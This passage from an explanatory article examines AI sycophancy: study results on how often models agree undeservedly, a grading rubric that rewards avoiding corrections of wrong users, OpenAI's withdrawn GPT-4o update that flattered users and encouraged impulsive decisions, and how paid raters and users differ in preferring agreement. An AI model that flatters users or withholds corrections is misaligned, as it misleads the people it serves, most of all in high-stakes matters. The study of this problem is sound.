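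Newer models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on prompts designed to invite undeserved agreement. Depending on the model, they failed to challenge the user when they should have in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. Most providers use preference data in some form, so this range suggests that training on it doesn't inevitably make a model highly sycophantic. Putting a short profile of the user before the prompt raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points, so the training data aren't the only influence.

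AI judges can also reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small Llama models trained with rubrics that emphasised 20 such values showed inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained with rubrics that emphasised the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

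### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

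The tests before release had missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. User approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, so a bias towards flattery could pass through both.

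This is the clearest case of ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also didn't say whether the main reward signal came from paid raters, so the episode doesn't show that paid raters' judgements would have prevented the problem.

### Paid raters and users

Users and paid raters judge answers under different conditions. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a medical answer may have asked because they didn't know the subject, and may like the answer because it confirms what they hoped. A developer can instruct a paid rater to look up any dose the answer gives before rating it, and can check the rater's work afterwards.

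Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of human preferences. Anthropic's came from paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena's from users, and Community Alignment's from annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user's claim. The table shows how often people preferred the answer that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

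| | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

All three groups preferred agreement when the user's factual claim was valid, which is often the right choice. They differed much more over invalid moral claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel. Arena users strongly preferred agreement, Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred it slightly, and the Community Alignment annotators tended to prefer disagreement. When the stakes were high, the preference for agreement roughly doubled among Arena users but mostly disappeared among the crowdworkers.

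This suggests that user votes can be a riskier source of training data when mistakes matter most. But the groups saw different prompts and answers, so the table can't isolate the effect of being paid. The researchers also didn't train any models on the labels.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that user feedback might encourage more sycophancy because people who rate answers to their own prompts may share the misconception in the prompt, and so prefer an answer that repeats it. This is a conjecture, and the comparison between Arena users and Anthropic's crowdworkers doesn't test it, because the crowdworkers also rated answers to their own prompts. A better test would collect ratings of the same pairs of answers from the people who wrote the prompts and from independent raters, then train one model on each set of ratings.
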